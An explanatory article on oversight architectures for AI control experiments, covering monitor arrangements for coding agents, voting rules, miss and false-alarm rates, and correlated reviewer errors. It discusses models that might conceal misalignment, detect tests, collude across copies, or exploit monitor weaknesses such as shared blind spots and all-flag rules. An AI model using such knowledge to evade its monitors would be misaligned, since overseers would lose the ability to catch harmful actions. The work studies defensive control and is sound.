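# Oversight architecture as a variable in AI control experiments

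## What an oversight architecture is and what a control experiment measures

AI control research studies how to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. Much other safety work tries to give a model good goals through training. Control research does not assume this has worked, and relies on safeguards around the model, such as programs that read its output, people who approve its actions, and limits on what it can access. A control experiment tests whether these safeguards hold, assuming the model under review is working against them. An oversight architecture is the arrangement of the reviewers: who checks whom, what each of them sees, how their verdicts combine, and who can stop an action. Two developers with the same models and staff can get different results by arranging them differently.

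A developer has reason to run such a test if nobody can rule out hostility by examining the model, even if the developer doesn't believe the model is hostile. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out the values the AI developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, concedes that training may leave a model with flawed values it does not know about. Asking a model about its values therefore settles little. Watching its behaviour in tests also helps less than one would hope, because some models can tell a test from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, warns that such a model may understate its harmful capabilities or conceal its misalignment.

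A developer can also argue that the model is not capable of serious harm. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen points out that this argument gets harder to sustain as models improve. The alternative miclchen gives is a "control argument", which accepts that the model may well be capable of harm but holds that the safeguards around it would detect and prevent that harm. A sound control argument applies regardless of the model's goals, but it depends on how reliable the monitoring is, which a control experiment can measure.

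### A coding agent and its reviewers

A coding agent is an AI model that edits a software project's files and runs commands, often for hours, on a task an engineer has set. Most of its commands are harmless, but a few could delete a production database or send a password to an outside server, so something has to check the commands before they take effect.

The agent is the untrusted model, which is capable and useful but may be working against the people who run it. The cheapest check is a monitor, a second AI model that reads each proposed command and flags the suspicious ones. The monitor is also called a trusted model if the developer judges it unlikely to be working against them, usually because it is a weaker model. That judgement could be wrong. A reviewer is any party that judges an action, including the monitor and the engineer who decides what to do about a flagged command.

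Systems like this are in everyday use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's own coding agent. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead unchecked. Actions that could do more damage go to a monitor, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the monitor reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and this second verdict determines whether the action is blocked. A blocked agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over.

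Anthropic tuned this monitor to catch agents that overstep their instructions out of eagerness or by mistake, and reports that it does not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own. The error rates it published for the system are therefore not results of a control experiment. But the system has the same parts as those tested in control experiments, and its error rates illustrate what such an experiment has to measure.

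### Five features that a designer can change

One can draw an architecture as a graph, with a point for each party and an arrow from each reviewer to whatever it reviews. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, used the word "architecture" in nearly this sense, comparing organizations to computers and electrical circuits. They compared two organizations that had the same fallible decision makers and accepted or rejected the same projects, but were arranged differently. Any difference in performance therefore had to come from the arrangement. Architecture matters because reviewers make mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz noted that the two organizations would perform identically if the decision makers never erred.

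The concept is less settled for AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that oversight architectures "are not well defined" and propose separating the static arrangement from the process that runs on it. A control experiment has to specify five features of the arrangement, all of which the coding agent has.

The first feature is who reviews whom. In auto mode, the monitor reviews the agent and any subagent it hands part of the work to. The second is what each reviewer sees. Anthropic's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead the monitor to a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the monitor did worse on a test set of overeager actions. The third is the order of review. The monitor checks a command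 before it runs, first with a fast pass and then with a slow one. The fourth is how verdicts combine. Auto mode uses an all-flag rule, which blocks a command only if both passes flag it. Under an any-flag rule, one flag would be enough.

The last feature is the authority to stop an action, which the same reviewer may have at some points but not others. When Anthropic's agent delegates work to a subagent, the monitor can refuse the handoff, but it can only attach a warning when the results come back. Gaube and colleagues caution that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

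Different settings of the five features give three basic designs for the coding agent.

| | Parallel | Hierarchical | Shared-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews whom | Two monitors each review the agent | A cheap monitor reviews the agent; a stronger reviewer rechecks what it flags | Several monitors review the agent and read one another's notes |
| What each reviewer sees | The task and the command, but no other verdict | The command, and the fact that someone flagged it | A common record of the conversation, past commands and earlier verdicts |
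| Order | At the same time | One after the other | In turns |
| How verdicts combine | Any-flag or all-flag rule | The last reviewer to look decides | Discussion, a vote or a final summary |
| Who can stop the command | Under an any-flag rule, either monitor | The higher reviewer | Whoever issues the joint verdict |

Real systems mix these designs. Auto mode is hierarchical, because the second pass reviews only what the first pass flagged, but both passes work from the same text.

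The word "hierarchy" can mislead because it names two arrangements with opposite weaknesses. In Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, the lower office forwards the projects it *accepts*, so a bad project has to get past both offices. The hierarchical design for the coding agent uses escalation, which means the cheap monitor forwards the commands it *flags*, and a harmful command has to get past only one of the two reviewers.

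### Misses, false alarms, usefulness and budget

The miss rate is the share of harmful actions the reviewers let through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions they flag. Usefulness is the amount of legitimate work the agent gets done under review. The review budget is the computing time, money and human attention the developer can devote to checking.

A miss rate depends on which harmful actions are tested. The full auto mode system missed 17% of 52 real commands in which an agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the safety company Apollo Research later tested the monitor with attacks built to find its weak points. The monitor missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after improvements, and Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on ordinary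 traffic. A control experiment needs a miss rate measured on adversarial attacks, because a hostile model would choose its harmful actions to get past the reviewers.

How much false alarms reduce usefulness depends on what happens after a flag. If every false alarm ended the agent's session, a session of 250 harmless commands would have a 63% chance of ending early at auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, assuming false alarms are independent (1 − 0.996²⁵⁰). In the actual design, a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

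Neither error rate is enough on its own to rank two architectures. A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero but is worthless. In a milder case, a version of Anthropic's monitor that saw only the agent's commands, and none of the user's messages, had the lowest miss rate of those Anthropic tested, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The two stages of auto mode show the difficulty in numbers:

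| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate on real overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

Out of 10,000 harmless commands, the fast pass alone would stop 850 and the full system 40. The full system also lets through more than twice the share of dangerous commands. Is it the better architecture? The table cannot answer that, because the two rows describe different levels of caution as well as different designs. Anthropic could make the fast pass less cautious until it, too, flagged only 0.4% of harmless commands. Its miss rate would then rise, perhaps past 17% and perhaps not. Only that figure would tell whether the second pass adds any skill or merely adds leniency. This is why a fair comparison first adjusts both architectures to the same false-alarm rate and then reads off the miss rates. (With only 52 dangerous commands in the sample, a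 small difference would mean little even then.)

The other fair comparison is at equal cost. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), a companion paper by Sah and Stiglitz, points out that enough decision makers, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly however fallible each one is, provided their decisions are better than random. Expense prevents this. If an architecture with five reviewers beats one with two, the result therefore shows little unless the two cost the same to run.

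Human attention is the part of the budget that runs out first. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the testers or the monitor. Still, a difference in caution alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The decline within a session matters for any experiment on architecture because the design determines how many cases a reviewer sees, which partly determines the reviewer's miss rate.

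Combining the human and the monitor under an any-flag rule would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the monitor alone. Stopping those six additional commands would have required a human decision on every command.

### "Oversight" and "control" in two literatures

"Control" and "oversight" have a longer history in management, where their meanings have drifted. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) starts from a review of company boards by Cullen and Brennan, who found that some writers used the two terms interchangeably. Cullen and Brennan defined control as the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself.

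Manheim and Homewood apply this distinction to AI. They treat control as operational, working before or during an event. Oversight either operates at the policy and governance level or comes after the event, often to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. Using a monitor to block a command is control in this sense, while having an engineer read last week's logs is oversight. They also count adversarial testing before release as oversight, so what AI researchers call a control experiment would be oversight under their definition.

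Whether a reviewer oversees a system or is a control within it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, a human quality inspector on an automated production line can be described as overseeing the line or as part of a single system that includes it. A coding agent and its monitor can also be described either way. Treating them as a single system is more useful for an experiment, because a miss rate is a property of the agent and its reviewers together.

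Research on human oversight of AI uses "oversight" broadly. Gaube and colleagues define it to include both monitoring and intervening. "Oversight architecture" follows that usage, so it includes the power to stop an action. The "control" in "control experiment" refers to the assumption that the model is hostile.

### How far an AI model resembles a human insider

Organizations have long had to guard against people they trust with access. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways", and note that replacing "person" with "entity" makes the definition work for AI. Security staff classify human insiders by traits that also apply to AI systems: whether they intend harm, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide it, when they became a threat, and how much they can access. Some remedies also apply,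 such as limiting access and continuing to monitor after granting trust. But Martin and Mercer note that AI systems do not need social ties as people do, and that it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system accountable.

Another difference matters more for the design of an architecture. A developer can copy a model, and the copies share its dispositions. Suppose that one employee in a hundred would abuse a position of trust. If a payment needs approval from two employees whose characters formed independently, the chance that both would abuse their positions is one in 10,000. But if there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that training has left a model hostile, and the developer has one copy of it check another, the chance that both are hostile is still one in a hundred.

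Most known human insiders turned against their organizations after they joined, one at a time, whereas a flaw from training is present in every copy of a model from the start. An attack that plants instructions in a file read by only one copy matches the human pattern more closely, because it corrupts only that copy.

However, copies do not always act alike. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) stresses that different instances of a model have separate contexts and share no memory, and that many work on a small subtask without knowing its place in the whole. Unlike two human colleagues, two copies may have no way to communicate, though they might reach the same plan separately. Askell and colleagues ask Claude models not to collude with other copies of themselves, but researchers running a control experiment cannot rely on that request, because they assume that such training has failed.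 Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another's output. The checker would then not be a copy of the model it checks, though the two may still err on the same cases.

Copying also makes the experiments possible. In an afternoon, an AI developer can put the same model through the same temptation a thousand times, with one supervisor in half of the trials and two in the rest, and with no memory of the earlier trials. A bank could not do this with a clerk, who would remember them.

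## How decision rules combine the errors of several reviewers

When two monitors disagree about a command, the oversight architecture determines whether it runs. Sah and Stiglitz compared organizations in 1984 and worked out how the decision rule affects their errors. Suppose two reviewers judge a project independently, and each approves it with probability p. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a "hierarchy", the project needs both approvals, so the organization accepts it with probability p². In a "polyarchy", either reviewer can accept the project alone, and a project that one rejects goes to the other. The organization rejects it only if both reviewers do, so it accepts with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p).

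The gap between the two probabilities is 2p(1 − p), the chance that the reviewers disagree. It is positive unless a reviewer is certain to accept or certain to reject. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, however "good" is defined. With the same reviewers, switching between the two rules reduces one type of error only by increasing the other.

For the coding agent, "approve" means "let the command run". Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy is then the any-flag rule, because one objection stops the command, and their polyarchy is the all-flag rule. Anthropic's auto mode, which uses escalation, is a polyarchy because a command runs if either pass approves it.

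### A worked case

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of harmful commands and flags 5% of harmless ones, and that the reviewers err independently. (Real reviewers often err on the same cases, which makes extra reviewers less valuable than these figures suggest.)

| Arrangement | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Two, any-flag rule | 0.2² = 4% | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% |
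| Two, all-flag rule | 1 − 0.8² = 36% | 0.05² = 0.25% |
| Three, majority rule | 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725% |

With two reviewers, the any-flag rule cuts misses to a fifth of a single reviewer's rate but nearly doubles false alarms. The all-flag rule nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than a third of the harmful commands. A single reviewer's miss and false-alarm rates are exactly halfway between those of the two rules. Only the majority of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, and it requires three reviews per command.

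Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treat all these rules as one rule with different approval thresholds. Every member of an n-person committee judges every project, and the committee accepts a project that gets at least k approvals. Setting k to n gives the any-flag rule, setting it to 1 gives the all-flag rule, and majority rule lies between them. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same model, finds that organizations using either extreme, a pure hierarchy (k = n) or a pure polyarchy (k = 1), usually give up some performance.

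### How base rates and costs pick the rule

A developer who cannot adjust the reviewers, perhaps because a vendor supplies them, can still choose how many flags it takes to stop a command. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) gives a formula for the best threshold in a committee of any size. In effect, the committee accepts a project once it has enough approvals to make its expected value positive, given how common good projects are and the loss from each type of error.

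The same reasoning works with flags. The reviewers in the worked case flag 80% of harmful commands and 5% of harmless ones, so each flag multiplies the odds of harm by 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05). Each pass divides those odds by 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.20). If one command in a thousand is harmful and three reviewers look at it, the possible outcomes are these:

| Flags out of three | Odds that the command is harmful | Stopping it pays if a miss costs more than |
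|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 107,000 | 107,000 false alarms |
| One | 1 to 1,400 | 1,400 false alarms |
| Two | 1 to 19 | 19 false alarms |
| Three | 4 to 1 | a quarter of a false alarm |

If one reviewer flags a command and two pass it, the command is slightly less suspect than it was before review, when the odds were 1 to 999. Stopping it can still be right if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The any-flag rule is best if a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the majority rule if it is as bad as 1,000, and the all-flag rule if it is as bad as 10. If a miss is worse than 107,000 false alarms, the developer should stop every command, which means not running the agent at all with these reviewers.

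For two reviewers, Sah and Stiglitz's profit formula gives a direct test. Write m for the miss rate of one reviewer, f for its false-alarm rate and h for the share of commands that are harmful. The any-flag rule beats the all-flag rule if

m(1 − m) × h × (cost of a miss) > f(1 − f) × (1 − h) × (cost of a false alarm).

In the worked example, where one command in a thousand is harmful, a miss has to be about 300 times as bad as a false alarm. If harmful and harmless commands were equally common and the two errors equally bad, the test would simply be whether the miss rate m is greater than the false-alarm rate f. A second reviewer would then help most by reducing whichever error individual reviewers make more often.

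The best rule also changes with the number of reviewers. In the 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the requirement should rise by less than the number of members added. The any-flag rule departs from this pattern because it gives every new member a veto. With nine reviewers from the worked case, it would stop 37% of harmless commands. If the two error rates are equal, the best rule moves toward a simple majority as the committee grows or as its members get better. If the mix of projects is worse, the best rule requires more approvals.

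The calculations above depend on the share of harmful commands, which nobody knows for a model that may be hostile, and on how serious a miss is, which people will disagree about. A developer can avoid both problems by deciding how many false alarms users will tolerate and then minimizing the miss rate at that level. This is the Neyman–Pearson formulation, and it requires varying how readily each reviewer flags commands, which the calculations so far have held constant.

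### Resetting the thresholds

Most monitors can give a score rather than just a verdict, and the developer picks the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful commands follow two bell curves of equal width, with centers about 2.5 standard deviations apart. One threshold then gives the error rates of the reviewer in the worked case, 20% misses and 5% false alarms. If the developer adjusts the thresholds so that every arrangement of reviewers has the same overall false-alarm rate, the miss rates are as follows.

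| False-alarm rate of the whole arrangement | One reviewer | Two, any-flag | Two, all-flag | Three, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 29% | 22% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 20% | 8.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

At the original thresholds, the any-flag rule missed 4% and the all-flag rule missed 36%. Nearly all of that gap arose because the any-flag rule flagged more readily. When both rules are set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the all-flag rule is slightly better. The all-flag rule is better when false alarms must be rare, and the any-flag rule is better when users can tolerate many, with the crossover at a false-alarm rate between 6% and 7%. According to *Optimal data fusion strategies using multiple-sensor detection systems*, Stearns showed in 1983 that the curves for two sensors must cross in this way. The same work shows that the best rule also depends on the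 shape of the score distributions, so the crossing point calculated for bell curves may be wrong for a real monitor.

The majority column has the lowest miss rates, but the majority rule uses a third review. If every rule used three reviewers and the overall false-alarm rate were 5%, the majority rule would still have the lowest miss rate in this example, at 2.0%, compared with 4.6% for the any-flag rule and 4.7% for the all-flag rule.

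To produce the same overall rate of false alarms, individual reviewers must flag harmless commands at very different rates under the two rules. For a combined rate of 5%, two reviewers can each flag only 2.5% of harmless commands under the any-flag rule, but should each flag about 22% under the all-flag rule. Sah and Stiglitz found the same tendency in organizations. A reviewer in a polyarchy should set a stricter standard for approval, because nobody checks a project after that reviewer approves it and because the other reviewer has already rejected some of the projects it receives.

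They also found that if each firm in a polyarchy sets its own standard to maximize the profit on the projects it accepts, the resulting standards may not maximize the firms' joint profit. Something similar could happen if two teams each tuned a monitor on that monitor's record alone and the developer then combined the monitors under an all-flag rule. It is safer to tune the monitors together, using the error rates of the whole arrangement.

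Reviewers benefit from adjusting their approval thresholds to offset the voting rule only when their evidence comes in degrees. In the 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz consider committee members who receive only a yes-or-no signal about each project. If the signal is right more often than wrong for both good and bad projects, each member does best to report it faithfully, whatever the committee's size or voting rule.

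### What the reviews cost

A committee of n reviewers who all vote at once needs n reviews per command, but reviewers working in turn can stop as soon as the outcome is certain. With two reviewers working in turn under the any-flag rule, the second must review everything the first passes, which is nearly all the traffic if most commands are harmless. Under the all-flag rule, the second reviews only what the first flags.

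With thresholds set for 5% false alarms overall, the any-flag rule takes about 1.97 reviews per harmless command and the all-flag rule about 1.22. Their miss rates were almost the same, so the all-flag rule is clearly the better choice at that operating point. The saving is larger if the first reviewer also costs less. Reviewing in turn takes longer than voting at once, though. Sah and Stiglitz note that if delay is costly for every accepted project, their hierarchy suffers most, because an accepted project has to pass every level. Under an any-flag rule, harmless commands likewise have to wait for every reviewer.

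### Weighing verdicts and passing on scores

Counting flags makes sense only if the reviewers are equally good. In *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, Chair and Varshney derive the best rule for reviewers of unequal quality who err independently. The rule takes a weighted average of the verdicts, with each reviewer's weight depending on their miss rate and false-alarm rate.

A strong reviewer might miss 10% of harmful commands and raise false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, while two weak reviewers each miss 40% and raise false alarms on 10%. A flag from the strong reviewer then multiplies the odds of harm by 90, and a pass from a weak one divides them by 2.25. If the strong reviewer flags a command and both weak ones pass it, the odds of harm still rise almost 18-fold, but a majority vote would let the command through. These multipliers are only as accurate as the error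 rates used to calculate them, which the developer has to measure for each reviewer on the kind of harm at issue.

Reducing a score to a verdict also loses information. If two reviewers from the bell-curve example passed their scores to a combiner that applied one threshold to the sum, they would miss 3.1% of harmful commands at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 8.2% under the better of the two voting rules. *Quasi-convexity and optimal binary fusion for distributed detection with identical sensors* (Shi, Sun and Wesel, 2001) bounds this loss for a family of noise distributions that includes the bell curve. In practice, matching the performance of sensors that report full-precision measurements takes fewer than twice as many yes-or-no sensors.

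Reviewers may report only verdicts because communicating more is difficult. Sah and Stiglitz assumed that members of an organization cannot share everything they know, because doing so takes too much time and effort. Sah adds that communication between people is fallible and can contaminate one person's judgment with another's mistakes. AI monitors can transmit a number without error, so the case for bare verdicts is weaker for them than for a committee of people. But adding scores requires knowing that a 7 from one monitor means the same as a 7 from another.

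### Many reviewers in parallel

Engineers have studied the same problem under the name "distributed detection," in which many sensors each send a short message to a "fusion center" that decides, for example, whether a target is present. In oversight, the sensors are the reviewers, and the fusion center is whatever combines their verdicts.

Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, analysed the case where the number of sensors grows without limit. The main assumption is that the observations are independent given the truth, so two reviewers of the same harmful command are no more likely to err together than chance implies. The observations also follow the same known distributions for every sensor. Each sensor sees only its own observation and sends one of a fixed number of messages to the fusion center, which makes the best possible use of them.

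Under these assumptions, the probability of a wrong final decision falls exponentially with the number of reviewers for any reasonable choice of thresholds, so each further reviewer eventually reduces it by about the same proportion. For example, when each reviewer misses 20%, a majority vote misses 10.4% with three reviewers, 5.8% with five, 3.3% with seven, 2.0% with nine and 1.2% with eleven.

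In the Neyman–Pearson version, the fusion center keeps the overall false-alarm rate below a fixed limit and minimizes misses. For yes-or-no reviewers with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the miss rate of the group then shrinks roughly as e^(−KN), where N is the number of reviewers and

K = (1 − f) ln[(1 − f)/m] + f ln[f/(1 − m)].

K measures how much a reviewer's verdicts differ between harmless and harmful commands. With 20% misses and 5% false alarms, K is about 1.34, so in a large group each further reviewer cuts the miss rate to about 26% of its previous value. Tsitsiklis proved that giving every reviewer the threshold that maximizes K is optimal in the limit of many reviewers. That threshold may differ greatly from the one a reviewer would choose on its own. In one of the paper's examples, each sensor reports whichever hypothesis fits its observation better, and K can be smaller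 than its maximum by an arbitrarily large factor.

Identical thresholds are not always best for small groups, and most architectures for a coding agent would have few reviewers. Tsitsiklis gives an example with two identical sensors, which can be restated for reviewers of commands. Suppose half of all commands are harmful. Harmless commands look clean 80% of the time and odd 20% of the time, while harmful ones look clean, odd or alarming with equal probability. If both reviewers flag everything that isn't clean, the best rule for combining their flags is wrong 23.6% of the time. If both flag only alarming commands, it is wrong 22.2% of the time. If one reviewer flags everything that isn't clean, the other flags only alarming commands, and either flag stops a command, the error rate falls to 21.1%. The gain is small, but it requires only giving two otherwise identical reviewers different thresholds.

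Independence affects both the error rates and the difficulty of designing the system. Tsitsiklis notes that without it, finding the best decision rules becomes computationally intractable even for two sensors. A developer whose monitors share blind spots would therefore have to compare arrangements by experiment.

### One verdict handed down a chain

Reviewers can also work in sequence. Each one examines the command, sees the previous reviewer's verdict, and passes on a single verdict of its own. The last reviewer's verdict decides the outcome. Any reviewer can overturn an earlier verdict, unlike in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, where an early rejection is final.

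Papastavrou and Athans (1989), in *Distributed Detection by a Large Team of Sensors in Tandem*, asked whether such a chain becomes error-free as it grows. They kept the assumption of independent observations and let every member follow the rule that is best for the team. One of their examples is a coin with a known bias of a to 1, where each member sees one toss and the team has to say whether the coin favours heads or tails. If both biases are equally likely beforehand, the error of an infinitely long chain is

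(0.5a + 1) / (a² + a + 1).

With a = 4, a member working alone is wrong 20% of the time, and the endless chain is wrong 14.3% of the time. Three such members who report in parallel and decide by majority vote are wrong 10.4% of the time.

The chain stalls because its verdict soon becomes more reliable than any single observation, so later members do best to repeat it and ignore their own evidence. Papastavrou and Athans proved that the error can reach zero only if observations can come arbitrarily close to proof of at least one of the two verdicts. Bell-curve scores meet this condition, because an extreme enough score is nearly proof, but even then the error falls slowly. If each member minimizes the error of its own verdict instead of the team's, the error can reach zero only if observations can come that close to proof of each verdict.

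Papastavrou and Athans suggest that the chain's error could reach zero if each message had one more possible value than there are hypotheses. This would involve adapting a scheme from the theory of machines with limited memory. A chain of monitors would need a third value besides "flag" and "pass".

Review can have several layers and still avoid this problem. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008) studied trees, in which reviewers report to intermediate reviewers who report to a final one, and limited the number of layers while the number of reviewers grew. With independent, identically distributed observations and a fixed false-alarm rate, the miss rate again falls exponentially, often at the same rate as when everyone reports directly to the combiner. In a chain, by contrast, every new reviewer adds a layer, and each reviewer hears from at most one other. A developer can therefore use intermediate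 reviewers with little loss of accuracy, provided that the layers stay few and that many verdicts are combined somewhere in the tree.

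## Why extra reviewers add less than their number suggests

In the worked case, a second independent reviewer under the any-flag rule cut the miss rate from 20% to 4%. Real reviewers rarely add that much. Sagan (2004) describes a similar problem with security guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear facilities, but Sagan warned that this could reduce security for three reasons. Each added guard can introduce a fault that defeats the whole system (common-mode error). Guards may make less effort when they know others are on duty (shirking). Managers who feel safer may take more risks (overcompensation).

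Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance, but replied that this shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. Whether more guards help depends on the strength of the three effects, which no public data measured at the time. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's hypotheses in a computer simulation, which supported two of the three. Researchers have since directly measured the main form of common-mode error in AI reviewers.

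### Common-mode error

Sagan uses the example of an aircraft. Extra engines make it less likely that every engine stops, but more likely that one catches fire and brings down the plane. In a guard force, the equivalent of the fire is an insider who helps the attackers. If one guard in a hundred would do this, a force of two has a 2% chance of including an insider, and a force of twenty has an 18% chance.

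In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, managers hire guards whenever security seems too low, but their capacity to supervise guards stays fixed. As the force outgrows its supervision, infiltration becomes more likely. Security improves at first, then falls before reaching its target, and the managers respond by hiring more guards. The simulation uses no field data, so it shows only that this result follows from Sagan's assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan proposes expanding supervision along with the force.

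Bunn points out that a larger force can also withstand an insider better. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among twenty should make little difference. A larger force also has enough people for a rule that two must be present wherever a single insider could cause a catastrophe.

Under an all-flag rule, one corrupted AI reviewer can let any command through by refusing to flag it. Under an any-flag rule, the command gets through only if the other reviewers also miss it. Even uncorrupted reviewers can fail together if they make the same mistakes.

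### The joint miss rate

Let E₁ equal 1 if the first reviewer misses a given harmful command and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ the same way for the second reviewer. The averages of E₁ and E₂ over all harmful commands are the reviewers' miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The average of E₁E₂ is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful commands that both reviewers miss.

The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

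joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of commands and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, both miss the same command 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 8.8% of the time, more than double the 4% for independent reviewers. When one reviewer misses a command, the other also misses it 44% of the time instead of 20%.

The same formula applies to false alarms. If ρ is 0.3 for both kinds of error, the pair from the worked case performs as follows:

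| Arrangement | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Any-flag rule, independent errors | 4% | 9.75% |
| Any-flag rule, ρ = 0.3 | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| All-flag rule, independent errors | 36% | 0.25% |
| All-flag rule, ρ = 0.3 | 31.2% | 1.7% |

Under both rules, the pair performs more like a single reviewer as the correlation between their errors rises. At ρ = 1, two reviewers with equal error rates make the same errors, so adding the second doubles the cost without improving performance.

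The joint miss rate cannot exceed min(p₁, p₂), because any command that both reviewers miss is one the better reviewer misses. If the reviewers miss 20% and 10% of commands, the joint rate is 2% when their errors are independent and 10% when the weaker reviewer misses everything the better one does. In the second case ρ is only 0.67, because the two miss rates differ. A correlation that looks moderate can therefore mean that the weaker reviewer adds nothing.

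Correlation between reviewers' misses raises their joint miss rate by the largest factor when the reviewers are good. Two reviewers who each miss 1% would jointly miss 0.01% if their misses were independent. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, they would jointly miss 0.31%, about 31 times as much.

### Twenty-seven programs with shared faults

The classic evidence on shared errors comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, separate programmers write several versions of a program from one specification, and a computer runs them all and compares the results. Swedish railways used two such programs to control traffic around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

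Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted and then ran on a million more, with a separate, heavily tested program supplying the correct answers.

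The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Versions from different universities also shared faults, so a common teacher or classroom cannot explain the shared faults.

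One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this from the angle at one of the points, but the angle may be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another. The first version also failed in all 37 of those cases, so running both would have caught none of them.

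About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility is that ordinary testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, monitors that have passed the same kind of testing could share more of their remaining errors than untested monitors.

Knight and Leveson found that the reliability of N-version programming could fall well below what it would be if the versions failed independently. They did not conclude that the method never works, and their experiment used short programs written by students. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The method has drawn new interest because AI has made extra versions cheap to write, according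 to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

### Shared mistakes in AI models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in answers to multiple-choice questions. They used records from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face the figures were 42% and 13%.

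Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Choosing models from different companies also does not guarantee that the models differ. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both erred on Helm, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

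These percentages suggest that the models' mistakes have common causes, but they are not values of ρ. They describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, whereas a monitor can miss a harmful command only by passing it.

A monitor may also share mistakes with the model it reviews. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. They measured each judge's similarity to 39 models by how often the two gave the same answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct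 and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%.

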